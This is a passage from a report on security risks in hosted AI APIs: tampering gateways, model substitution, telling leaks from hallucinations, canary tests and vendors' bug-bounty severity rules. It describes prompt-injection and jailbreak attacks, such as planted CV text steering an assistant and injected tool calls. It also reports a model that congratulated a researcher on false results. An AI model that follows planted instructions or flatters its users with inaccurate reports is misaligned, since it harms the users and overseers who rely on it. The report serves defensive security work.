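A gateway can change an answer after the model has produced it. The firm's program cannot detect the change from its TLS connection, which protects the text only after it leaves the gateway. Such changes matter most when the answer contains instructions that software will carry out. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that a coding agent's responses may include file edits, commands and software packages to install. If a gateway replaces a package's name with the name of a malicious one, the agent may install it with the developer's permissions.

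The relay doesn't need to influence the model, whereas planted text must do so for prompt injection to work. Training the model to resist attacks therefore provides no protection against the relay.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrated how someone with a default low-privilege account could combine three further flaws to take control of a LiteLLM server. The researchers then used the gateway to insert tool calls into the answers that agents such as Claude Code received. An attacker can therefore use an honest company's gateway to alter outputs, as a dishonest relay would, without the company's knowledge.

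Some relays have apparently done this deliberately. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that found relays in use that manipulated tool calls or stole secrets. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), an essay on a personal website, says nine relays were caught inserting malicious code. This establishes that the practice exists, but not how common it is among all relays.

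### Selling one model and serving another

A reseller can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Zhou and colleagues' survey of hosted-model security gives a formal definition of the honest service. For every request *x*, Zhou and colleagues require:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε and *c*(*S*, *x*) = π(τ(*x*))

*M*\* is the model in the contract and *S* is whatever actually serves the request. *D* measures the difference between the answers they tend to give, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The second condition requires the charge *c* to equal the published price π for the tokens used, τ.

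*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that customers often use because of regional restrictions or high official prices. It found that model substitution was widespread among the services it tested. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You*, apparently describing the same audit, reports that 45.83% failed a test of the model's identity. That percentage matches 11 out of 24, so the sample may have been small. Because the audit covered unofficial resellers, its result does not apply to gateways in general.

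The audit recommends, among other checks, running a set of test questions in at least three separate sessions. A relay is suspect if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%, or if the standard deviation of its response time exceeds 15% of the average. This can expose a relay that keeps switching models, but it would miss one that always serves the same cheap model, because the results would be steady. To catch that, the tester also has to compare the results with those from the official API.

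Partial substitution is harder to detect. Suppose the genuine model gets 80% of test questions right, the cheaper one gets 60%, and the relay swaps one request in ten. The expected score is:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

On a 400-question test, chance typically moves the score by about two percentage points, which is as large as the drop. With 3,600 questions, the drop would be about three times the typical chance variation. But an honest provider's settings might also lower the score by two points. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several settings that customers usually can't see, including the sampling temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts.

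TokenRhythm Technologies designed API-TAIL to distinguish the two causes. Its developers reason that a change of settings affects all the answers somewhat, while partial substitution adds a few that would be very unusual for the genuine model. The method therefore looks for those few answers instead of comparing averages. The developers report that it detected low rates of substitution with few queries and controlled false alarms across honest providers. A relay could presumably still pass by recognising the test and using the genuine model for it.

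Testing a model's answers also can't reveal where the model ran. Novita's misrouted requests apparently went to genuine MiniMax models, so the answers would have looked normal.

### What a customer can do

The recruitment firm can contract directly with a major provider for sensitive work, which removes the intermediaries and leaves one company's policy to check. The provider can still suffer a breach or share data with others. If the firm runs a model on its own computers, the prompts need not leave them. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, however, and Dragos considers running a model locally worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive data.

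If the firm needs a gateway, it should choose which providers the gateway uses instead of accepting the default pool, and avoid marketplaces that select the cheapest seller. On OpenRouter, a customer can restrict requests to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints and exclude providers that may store data. A provider that doesn't train on prompts may still keep them, so opting out of training is not enough. The firm should check that each setting changes where its requests go.

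The firm should also set the API address where users and project files cannot override it, and block its programs from contacting other model services. If the firm runs its own gateway, Check Point recommends removing unused accounts and testing whether user restrictions work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* warns that LiteLLM may also be running inside another product, so the firm has to look for copies it did not install.

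Software can remove passwords and keys in known formats from prompts before they leave the firm, but it will miss a confidential paragraph in a CV. Responses can contain credentials too, so the gateway's logs should either pass through the same filter or leave out the response text. Anyone who has already sent a working key through an exposed service should revoke that key.

Hardware could eventually prevent a gateway's operator from reading the text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the gateway in a protected area of the processor that lets customers verify what program it is running. But the operator has to install such a system. Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt by themselves against a provider.

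Customers can plant their own canaries without anyone's cooperation. A firm could put a different key to an empty account in the prompts it sends along each route, and treat any use of a key as a security incident. It could tell from the key which route to shut off first.

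## How can one tell whether a suspicious output is a real leak?

Suppose the recruitment firm's assistant returns a CV that nobody at the firm uploaded. It could belong to another customer's applicant, since service faults do sometimes show people a stranger's data, as ChatGPT's did in March 2023. But a language model can also write a convincing CV for a person who doesn't exist. A strange output has at least five possible explanations:

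- The model invented it.
- The model memorised it from public text during training.
- It comes from the tester's own earlier input, through a cache, a stored memory or a bug in the tester's program.
- A fault in the provider's servers garbled the answer.
- It is another customer's data.

### The notebook from the Gemini API

hCaptcha, a company that sells tests for telling people from bots, had to choose between these explanations when it examined Google's Gemini API. hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026), published on 18 February, describes how its researchers deliberately triggered an error and received what looked like another user's prompt. It contained a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines program code with the results of running it. The code trained a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative.

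None of hCaptcha's test inputs concerned programming or machine learning, so the model had no obvious reason to invent such a notebook. The error could also plausibly have triggered a memory bug, in which a program reads part of the server's memory that holds someone else's request.

Models can produce code without any request for it. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models short openings with no subject, such as "Actually,", and left out the markers that normally show where a user's message begins and ends. The models mostly wrote coherent text on a wide range of subjects. About 27% of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming. When the markers were present, models often responded by asking what the user wanted.

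Models can also write users' requests. *Magpie* (2024) reports that chat models generated plausible user questions when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. If hCaptcha's error removed its prompt or broke the chat format, Gemini might have generated what looked like a stranger's request in the same way. This is speculative, since Kwon and Zou tested only open models and nobody outside Google knows what the error did.

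hCaptcha searched the web for the distinctive parts of the notebook and found no identical text. That makes word-for-word memorisation less likely, although a web search doesn't cover everything in a training set and a model may reproduce a text with small changes. The search can't help to decide between an invention and a leak, because neither would normally appear online.

The notebook's internal contradictions are more informative. hCaptcha lists seven kinds, including these:

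- The code splits each review into a list of words, then applies a function that works only on unsplit text. That should have stopped the program, yet the notebook shows a normal result.
- The code builds a table of 40,000 rows and 146,144 columns. At eight bytes per number, the table would take up about 46.8 gigabytes, more than most computers can hold. The notebook nevertheless gives the table's size and reports a lack of memory only at later steps.
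- The code loads a tool from "naive_identity_matrix", a part of the scikit-learn library that does not exist. Further down, it loads the same tool from the correct place.
- The code makes predictions with a classifier whose training had apparently failed.

hCaptcha also offers innocent explanations. Someone may have edited the code after running it, pasted several runs together, or typed "memory limit error" as a note. These habits don't readily explain the nonexistent part of the library, which looks more like a model's mistake. But another customer could have sent Gemini a notebook that a model had written earlier. The contradictions are therefore evidence about who wrote the notebook, and only indirectly about how hCaptcha received it.

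The notebook has 50,000 reviews, half of them positive, which matches a well-known public dataset from the film site IMDB. This is only weak evidence of a leak, because a model could have learned those numbers from public notebooks about the same dataset.

Google could not reproduce the fault and concluded that the output might be a hallucination, or text the model invented. hCaptcha considers this possible but has left the question open. A memory bug may depend on what else the server is doing, so Google's failure to reproduce the fault is weak evidence against a leak. Hallucination still seems more likely, mainly because of the nonexistent library part.

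### Inventions that look like private data

Matthew Green, who tested the replay of encrypted reasoning, had similar trouble when he tried to extract the providers' own system prompts. In the same post on Cryptography Engineering, he writes that GPT-5 and Claude models have no system prompt when a developer uses them through the API. Their outputs still referred to one, and further prompting produced plausible but made-up text. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching mentions a hidden message at the start of each request, so Green's statement may not be strictly true of OpenAI's models.

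Green used another model, Kimi 2.6, to help run the experiments, and it congratulated him on each false result. He could compare the output with the right answer when he extracted secrets he had planted himself, but he had nothing to compare a supposed system prompt with.

Models also invent details when part of the input is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without including the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Newer versions of a model sometimes did this more often than older ones. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence 57.3% to 75.0% of the time.

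The invented descriptions in Asadi and colleagues' tests included car licence plates, expiry dates and medical diagnoses. A failed upload can also lead a model to invent a description, with no warning that the image is missing. A clinic could therefore receive a detailed description of a brain scan it never sent and conclude that the scan belongs to another clinic's patient. Before suspecting a leak, the clinic should check that its request contained an image.

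Even real personal details don't prove a leak. Kwon and Zou found working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts in the repetitive text that Llama models sometimes produced. The links probably came from the models' training data.

### Faults that garble text or return the tester's own input

A server can corrupt an answer without mixing in another customer's text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected Claude in August and September of that year. One of them occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Replies to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. This error in how the server chose tokens could produce a stray Thai greeting that might look like a fragment of somebody else's conversation.

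The faults were also hard to reproduce. A bug in the software that picks the most likely tokens could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. Separately, Anthropic's system misrouted some requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. Follow-up requests usually went back to the same server, so one person could have repeated problems while another had none. In the worst hour, this routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

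In other cases, an answer seems to contain the tester's own earlier input. The developer Adrian Cable reported such a case on Google's developer forum in *Vertex API with context cache leaks prompt state between generateContent calls*. He sent Gemini a picture of a cat and asked what it was, then did the same with a picture of a dog in a separate request. He ran this test on two Google services, the Gemini API and Vertex AI, with and without a context cache, which stores text that a developer wants to reuse.

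| Service | Answers without a context cache | Answers with a context cache |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Cat, dog | Cat, dog |
| Vertex AI | Cat, dog | Cat, cat |

The error appeared only on Vertex AI with a cache, so neither the model nor caching in general can explain it. It is less clear where the second "cat" came from. The model might have received the first picture again, or received no picture and guessed. Cable could have distinguished the two by using pictures of random numbers. Both pictures were his own, so the test also couldn't show whether data passed between customers.

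Google ran Cable's code and could not reproduce the problem. But Cable and a second developer described the same behaviour in another thread, *Image caching leads to wrong behavior of gemini?*, and Google later said there that the issue was resolved. A fault may therefore be real even if the provider cannot reproduce it.

A 2026 forum post, *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, describes a case without images. A developer had Gemini write two profiles of the same preferred stock, nearly two hours apart, from two different sets of research notes. The stock's price was $14.23 in the first set and $14.26 in the second, yet the second profile gave $14.23. Twenty of its 24 fields were identical to those in the first profile.

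The developer inspected the second request and found only the new figures in it. The two responses had different identifiers and used different amounts of hidden reasoning, so the service had not simply sent the first response again. The developer also found no cache in their own code or in LiteLLM, which relayed the requests. Repeating the test without LiteLLM would rule out LiteLLM more firmly. The cause is still unknown, but the old figures were the developer's own, and they never found one company's details in another company's profile.

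### How to test for a leak between customers

A tester can look for a leak without accessing anyone else's data by using a second account of their own as the victim. The test has five steps.

1. Fix the test before looking at any results. The tester writes down how many attempts to make and which output will count as a leak. Otherwise, someone who reads enough outputs will probably find one that looks private. If one ordinary answer in 5,000 contains a convincing stranger's document, there is an 86% chance of finding at least one in 10,000 answers.

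2. Repeat the request in fresh accounts, with no stored files, memories or earlier conversations. If the strange text appears again, the first account's history can't be the source. If the wording is the same every time, the model has probably memorised it or tends to invent it, since other customers' live data would keep changing. If the text doesn't appear again, this rules out very little, because many faults are intermittent.

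3. Change one thing at a time, and repeat each version several times. hCaptcha's researchers, for example, could send the same input without triggering the error. If the notebook still appeared, the error would not be the cause. The tester can also try the same model on another platform. If the problem disappears there, the serving software is a more likely cause than the model's training.

4. Plant a canary in the second account. This should be a long random string, such as 32 hexadecimal digits, that a program generates. The tester sends it from the second account while triggering the error in the first. The accounts should belong to separate organisations and connect directly to the provider, because a gateway could mix up the requests itself. The string must also stay out of any folder that the first account's coding tools can read. If the first account returns it, the tester has ruled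 out invention, memorised text and garbling. To check for mistakes in the set-up, the tester can generate another string and send it nowhere. If that string appears too, the tester's own computer is probably the source.

5. Ask the provider to check its logs. The tester should supply the request's identifier, its time, the model's name and the full output. A match with a long, unusual prompt that another customer had recently sent would be strong evidence of a leak. The logs may also reveal whether an error occurred and what caused it.

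A log search that finds no match rules out a leak only from the traffic that the logs cover. hCaptcha suggests that providers probably keep either customers' prompts or hashes of them. But a hash of a whole prompt won't match a fragment of it, and a customer with zero data retention may have left no text to search. Anthropic reports that its privacy controls made the 2025 faults harder to investigate, because those controls limit engineers' access to users' conversations.

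Confirming a leak that doesn't return readable text requires other evidence, such as the token counts that Panfilov and colleagues compared, the response times that Gu and colleagues measured, or the use of planted keys that Dragos recorded.

### How much should one clue count?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine a clue with how common leaks are to begin with. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

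odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue if there is a leak) / P(clue if there is no leak)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of outputs that look like a stranger's data are real leaks. A tester then notices a clue that is 20 times as likely in a real leak as in a false alarm, such as text unrelated to any of their inputs. The clue raises the odds of a leak from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%.

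1/99 × 20 = 20/99, so the probability is 20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%

The same calculation works with counts. Among 1,000 such outputs, 10 are leaks and 990 are not. If the clue appears in 80% of the leaks and 4% of the others, it appears in 8 leaks and about 40 other outputs. Only about one in six outputs with the clue is a leak.

Evidence against a leak lowers the odds in the same way. If contradictions like those in hCaptcha's notebook were five times as common in invented documents as in leaked ones, the odds would fall from 20/99 to 4/99, and the probability to about 4%. Multiplying like this is valid only if each clue adds new information. A tester who has already counted the unrelated subject should give little extra weight to the lack of a match online, since an invented notebook would not be online either.

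A canary is far stronger evidence. The chance of a model guessing 32 random hexadecimal digits is one in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸, so the tester's own mistakes are a much bigger concern. Suppose the test has a 10% chance of returning the canary if the leak exists, and a one in 100,000 chance of returning it through some mistake. The canary is then 10,000 times as likely under a leak:

20/99 × 10,000 ≈ 2,020, so the probability is about 99.95%

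If the canary doesn't come back, the probability of a real leak falls only from 17% to about 15%, because the test would miss a real leak 90% of the time. After 50 independent failures, it would be about 0.1%. These figures assume that each test has a 10% chance of success, which an outside tester usually can't check. If a fault returned random customers' data, it might return the tester's canary only once in millions of attempts, and 50 failures would be almost no evidence against it.

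## When does a finding count as a vulnerability, and how severe is it?

After confirming that a reported leak is real, a provider still has to decide whether the leak is a security vulnerability and how urgently to fix it. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for this. They broadly agree that stealing another user's data through an AI product is serious, but they differ on leaked system prompts and partial copies of a model's weights. Few of their rules mention cache timing or replayed reasoning.

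### The tests behind a rating

*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a 2023 Microsoft announcement, requires a finding to affect someone other than the attacker to count as a vulnerability. If a recruiter makes the firm's assistant write nonsense that only the recruiter sees, Microsoft treats this as product feedback. If a hidden line in a CV changes the assistant's recommendation to the recruiter, the severity is higher because the answer affects other people.

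Planted text also has to change the model's behaviour substantially to count as a vulnerability. Making the model carry out a completely different task qualifies, but getting an irrelevant sentence into the prompt does not. If an attacker infers hidden information instead of reading it, Microsoft asks how accurate or confident the attacker can be. A single fast reply that might indicate a cached prompt would probably not be enough, but hundreds of timings might be.

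The rating then depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the victim has to do anything. Microsoft currently rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops one level, to important. Under this rule, EchoLeak is critical because it needed no click, and SearchLeak is important because it needed one. Microsoft treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the attack is.

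For information inferred through the model itself, the rating depends on how Microsoft classifies the data.

| What the attacker obtains | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| A record from the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Confirmation that a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
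| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

Flaws that leak the same CV can therefore receive different severity ratings, even though the applicant might reasonably consider them equally bad. If a planted e-mail makes an assistant send out the CV without the user clicking anything, the flaw is rated critical. If an attacker gets the model to reveal the CV after another user has entered it, the flaw is rated important. If a server fault delivers the CV to the wrong account, as happened with ChatGPT's conversation titles in 2023, Microsoft's ordinary rules for information disclosure apply.

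Microsoft makes an exception for system prompts and does not consider extracting them a vulnerability, whatever method the attacker uses. The 2023 announcement had listed prompt extraction as a vulnerability whose severity depended on the prompt's contents. The newer rule is consistent with the advice to write system prompts assuming that users will read them, but it makes no explicit exception for a prompt that contains a password.

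### Google's criteria in 2023 and its current programme

In October 2023, Google published a list of the AI findings it would reward. It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts or assets, as well as injections into tools whose responses directly affected decisions about victims. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Extracting training data counted only if it revealed sensitive, non-public information, so extracting most of a published novel would not have earned a security reward. Google sent complaints about copyrighted text to a separate channel.

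Google accepted reports of model theft only if the attacker extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Microsoft's broader example of model theft is a functionally equivalent copy made from the model's answers alone. Ordinary distillation might not fit that example either, because a distilled model may give different answers.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* combined these criteria with a grid of impact and probability. A finding earned only public credit if both were low, $1,337 if impact was high but probability was low, and up to $13,337 if both were high. "Probability" covered obstacles such as having to guess a victim's ID, and the chance that the victim would notice. It did not specifically measure how often a model followed a malicious prompt.

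Google moved AI findings into a separate reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, rewards depend on the harm and the product. Reporting an attack that modifies a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product such as Search or Gemini Apps, and up to $15,000 for a standard product such as AI Studio. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 for Google's other products. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single reward to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

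SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is outside the scope of Google's AI bug bounty programme, while TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* helps reconcile these accounts with an example in which a planted instruction makes a model summarise someone's e-mail and send the summary to the attacker's account. Google would accept this as data theft. It apparently pays for injections that cause harm, but not for those that only change what the model writes.

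This example also covers a case missing from the 2023 list, which included injections only if they changed the victim's account or affected a decision. An attack that only read the victim's e-mail might have done neither, although Google also accepted unlisted findings that met its general standards.

Google's rule on model theft may have become narrower. Miliani (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*, describes the accepted finding as the theft of "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters". Recovering one layer of a model, however accurately, would not fit that description.

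In Google's main reward programme, the size of a reward can also determine whether Google publishes the report. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish most reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, after a fix and a waiting period.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI (2026) introduced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for harmful flaws that might not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The programme covers third-party prompt injections that take over a user's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

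The programme also accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. A researcher who got a weaker model to write out a stronger model's hidden reasoning could therefore report it there, even if the reasoning contained no personal data. Reports of flaws that give users access to data beyond their permissions go to OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty. Replaying a stranger's reasoning block could fall under either programme, and OpenAI's teams can transfer reports between the two.

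Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in its systems, such as SQL injection and faulty permissions, but excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with the content of prompts and responses. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty policy similarly limits the programme to infrastructure and code. Researchers must supply a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close AI-written theoretical reports.

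Neither policy mentions prompt injection by name. An attack in which a planted web page makes Claude send out a user's files involves both the model's response and the permissions and tools that let the files leave. The researcher would have a better case for a reward if the report identified a flaw in the surrounding software, such as a way to bypass a permission request in Claude Code. Anthropic accepts reports of such bypasses, though it warns that many will duplicate problems it is already fixing.

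Anthropic may pay $100 for a report if it responds only by describing the risk in its documentation. Matthew Green's report on replayed reasoning might have fallen into this category, since Anthropic told him it might warn developers.

A company can leave jailbreaks out of its security programme and still consider them important. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of prompts, if it draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. This maximum is higher than the one Google offers, including bonuses, for finding a way to steal a user's data.

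### What OWASP, CWE, CVE and CVSS do

Companies also use four public systems that are not tied to one provider.

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and has separate entries for sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. It places model extraction under "unbounded consumption", which covers excessive use of a model. The list helps developers decide what to check, but it does not rate individual findings.

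The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. CWE-1427, for example, covers programs that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. CWE-208 covers timing differences that reveal information, such as those a shared prompt cache can produce.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns an identifier to a specific vulnerability so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

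For example, CWE has a category for missing permission checks, and CVE-2026-35029 identifies one such flaw in the LiteLLM gateway. A company can search for that identifier, find that version 1.83.0 contains the fix, and use the CVSS score to decide how soon to install it.

A CVSS score combines the damage a flaw can do with how easy it is to exploit. In version 3.1, when the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

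impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *L* × *P* × *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *V* represents where the attacker has to be, *L* how complex the attack is, *P* what access it requires, and *U* whether the victim has to act. Each possible rating has a fixed numerical value.

Suppose an outsider can steal all of an application's data over the internet without an account. The attacker can't change the data or stop the service, so *C* is 0.56 while *I* and *A* are 0, and the impact is about 3.60. If the victim does not have to act, the exploitability is:

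8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The two parts add up to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. If the victim has to click a link, *U* falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 6.5.

### Where these systems fit language models badly

CVSS doesn't measure how often an attack works. An attack's complexity is either low or high, and choosing "high" reduces the score in the example from 7.5 to 5.9. The score is then 5.9 whether the attack succeeds on half of all attempts or one in a thousand. Version 4.0 adds a metric for conditions that the attack depends on, but still doesn't include a success rate.

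OpenAI's 50% requirement deals with this directly, but it can exclude serious attacks. If a planted e-mail works 10% of the time and the attacker can send 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, provided the attempts are independent. A few trials also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An attack that works 40% of the time would succeed at least five times in about 37% of ten-trial tests, and so appear to meet the requirement.

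Providers also have difficulty confirming rare faults. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when an attack fails, staff may not know whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, 50 attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, and staff would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work.

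Hosted services also don't fit well into a system designed for software that customers install. A LiteLLM administrator can compare the installed version with the fixed one, but a developer who uses a hosted model usually can't tell which version of the server software handled a request, and the provider can change it without notice. Google adds that a problem may disappear and return as the model's training changes.

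A vulnerability in a hosted service can receive a CVE identifier even when customers have nothing to install, as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot did. The identifier was a public record that companies could use to find out when their data had been at risk.

The harm also depends on what the application can do. A planted sentence that changes a chatbot's film recommendation may do little harm, but if the model can read an inbox and send e-mail, the same weakness can expose a company's correspondence. A severity score for the model alone would therefore be misleading, and each application may need its own assessment.

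Assessors can disagree even about a single application. EchoLeak has a score of 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which matches the calculation above. Microsoft gave it 9.3, which matches the formula for wider damage if the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and lets the attacker alter some data. Neither score is clearly wrong, because the boundary between Copilot and the e-mails and files it retrieves isn't obvious.

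### Five findings under three schemes

In this table, "no answer" means that the scheme has no category that clearly covers the finding. OWASP's numbers are from its 2025 list.

| Finding | Microsoft | Google | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt extraction | Not a vulnerability | Accepted in 2023 only if the prompt contained sensitive information | LLM07, system prompt leakage |
| Recovery of the last weight matrix | Critical if the weights are confidential, but no answer on whether one layer is enough | Exact weights required in 2023, complete parameters since 2025, so probably excluded | LLM10, unbounded consumption |
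| Cache timing that confirms a guessed prompt | No answer; important if the attacker reconstructs another user's confidential input | No answer | No answer; LLM02, sensitive information disclosure, is closest |
| Replayed reasoning | No answer for the attacker's own block; important if it reveals another user's confidential input | No answer for the attacker's own block; possibly data theft if it reveals another user's secrets | No answer; LLM02 is closest |
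| Zero-click theft of another user's data | Critical | Accepted, up to $15,000 | LLM01, prompt injection |

The weight matrix is the hardest of these to classify. Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact width of several OpenAI models, but the weights they extracted from two of them were correct only up to an unknown transformation. The width could count as an exact detail of the architecture and the weights as an inexact copy. Google changed its API after learning of the attack, so a finding that might not earn a reward can still lead to a fix.

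Cache timing and replay fall between categories because neither a fast reply nor an accepted block necessarily gives the attacker any readable data.

### Should a broken guarantee count before anyone exploits it?

Google gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its rewards. Jailbreaks usually affect only the attacker's own session, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. Google can't easily reward only the first person to report a jailbreak, because it is hard to tell whether two differently worded ones are the same flaw. The supply of jailbreaks may also be endless, and there may be no fix that stops them all. Google acknowledges that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers have repeatedly asked it to include them.

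These are good reasons for handling jailbreaks separately. A missing permission check has a definite fix, whereas training a model to refuse one wording may leave many others that still work. Anthropic's programme makes the problem more manageable by accepting only universal jailbreaks and testing them on a fixed set of questions.

Requiring researchers to demonstrate harm also has a practical benefit. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, partly because AI agents write them. If a provider investigated every design that might someday become dangerous, it would have less time for flaws that already expose customers' data. Under Anthropic's rules, a working demonstration helps separate real flaws from theoretical ones.

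This argument is weaker for replay than for jailbreaks. Replay between accounts, which Green demonstrated, affects the separation between customers. A provider could have prevented it by checking which account had received the block, without anticipating every wording an attacker might use.

Under Microsoft's test of the attacker's accuracy, a flaw's rating can depend heavily on when it is assessed. Green could not recover hidden text reliably in May, so his finding might have failed that test. Panfilov and colleagues could do so by July, although the servers' mistake had not changed. The flaw would then have been important if it revealed someone's confidential input. OpenAI says other people had also begun trying to exploit it in early July, so waiting for proof of harm left the provider little time.

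The providers could reply that they never promised to tie a block of hidden reasoning to one account or conversation. If customers may legitimately move a block, for example to switch models, accepting it in a new place does not always break a guarantee. This defence is fair for moves within an account but much weaker for moves between unrelated accounts, because few customers would expect a stranger to be able to use their hidden reasoning.

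A provider can acknowledge a design flaw without rating it as severe. It could record replay between accounts as a low-severity vulnerability, set a date for fixing it, and raise the rating if someone recovers readable text. OpenAI's safety programme already allows something similar, since it may reward an unlisted flaw that has a specific fix and provides a direct path to user harm. A researcher would still have to show that path, but could do so without reading a stranger's data.

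## How are findings reported, fixed and published?

Researchers usually report a flaw through coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the affected company privately and publish the details after it has had time to fix the problem. When the flaw is in installed software, outsiders can examine the program, repeat the attack on the same version and check the fix. They can't do this reliably with a hosted model, so they depend more on the report and the provider's reply.

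### From private notice to publication

A researcher first has to work out which company is responsible for the flaw. If the recruitment firm's assistant reveals a stranger's CV, the fault could lie with the firm, its gateway or the model provider. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no reporting channel at 96 of 264 AI companies. It recommends that a company building on someone else's model forward relevant reports to that model's provider or tell researchers which provider it uses. When several providers share a weakness, as they did with replayed reasoning blocks, the researcher has to notify each of them.

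The company should acknowledge the report and say when it will respond. A deadline is particularly useful for a hosted model, because the company may replace the model before responding, and outsiders can then no longer repeat the test.

Next, the provider's staff try to reproduce the flaw. The researcher can't send them a copy of the vulnerable system, so the staff need enough detail about the original requests to find them in the logs. Reproducing the flaw may also take many attempts. Researchers should send any replay scripts with the first report, because Matthew Green's reached OpenAI too late to change its verdict that his report was unreproducible.

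Repairs can be much faster for a hosted service. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe an attack they carried out on 25 July for the security company Hacktron. They took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's help forum, with a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system. OpenAI fixed its part for everyone about 14 hours after the report. Discourse had a fix ready two days later, but organisations running their own copy of the software had to rebuild it.

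After the repair, the researcher repeats the attack. Suppose it worked in 12 of 40 attempts before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards. That leaves considerable doubt, because an attack that still worked 14% of the time would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. With 100 failures in a row, that 14% falls to about 3%. The researcher should also try variations, as the Dropbox team did when it found that OpenAI's filter for repeated words missed repeated phrases. It also helps to ask the provider what it changed, since an attack that stopped working only because a new model happened to resist it may work on the next model.

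The last step is publication. Users of installed software learn from an announcement that they need to update, while customers of a hosted service mainly learn when their data was at risk. If several providers have the same flaw, publishing as soon as the first one has fixed it would expose the customers of the others.

AI tools may make it harder to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley worries that providers train models on the prompts people use to find and fix flaws, so that a later user could obtain the details. He acknowledges that this would take time, which suggests that a short period of secrecy might still work. His more immediate concern is that if one researcher found a flaw with a language model, someone else probably can too. He is tempted to stop keeping such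 flaws secret altogether. But if a flaw in a hosted service is published before it is repaired, customers can do little to protect themselves except stop using the service.

### What a useful report contains

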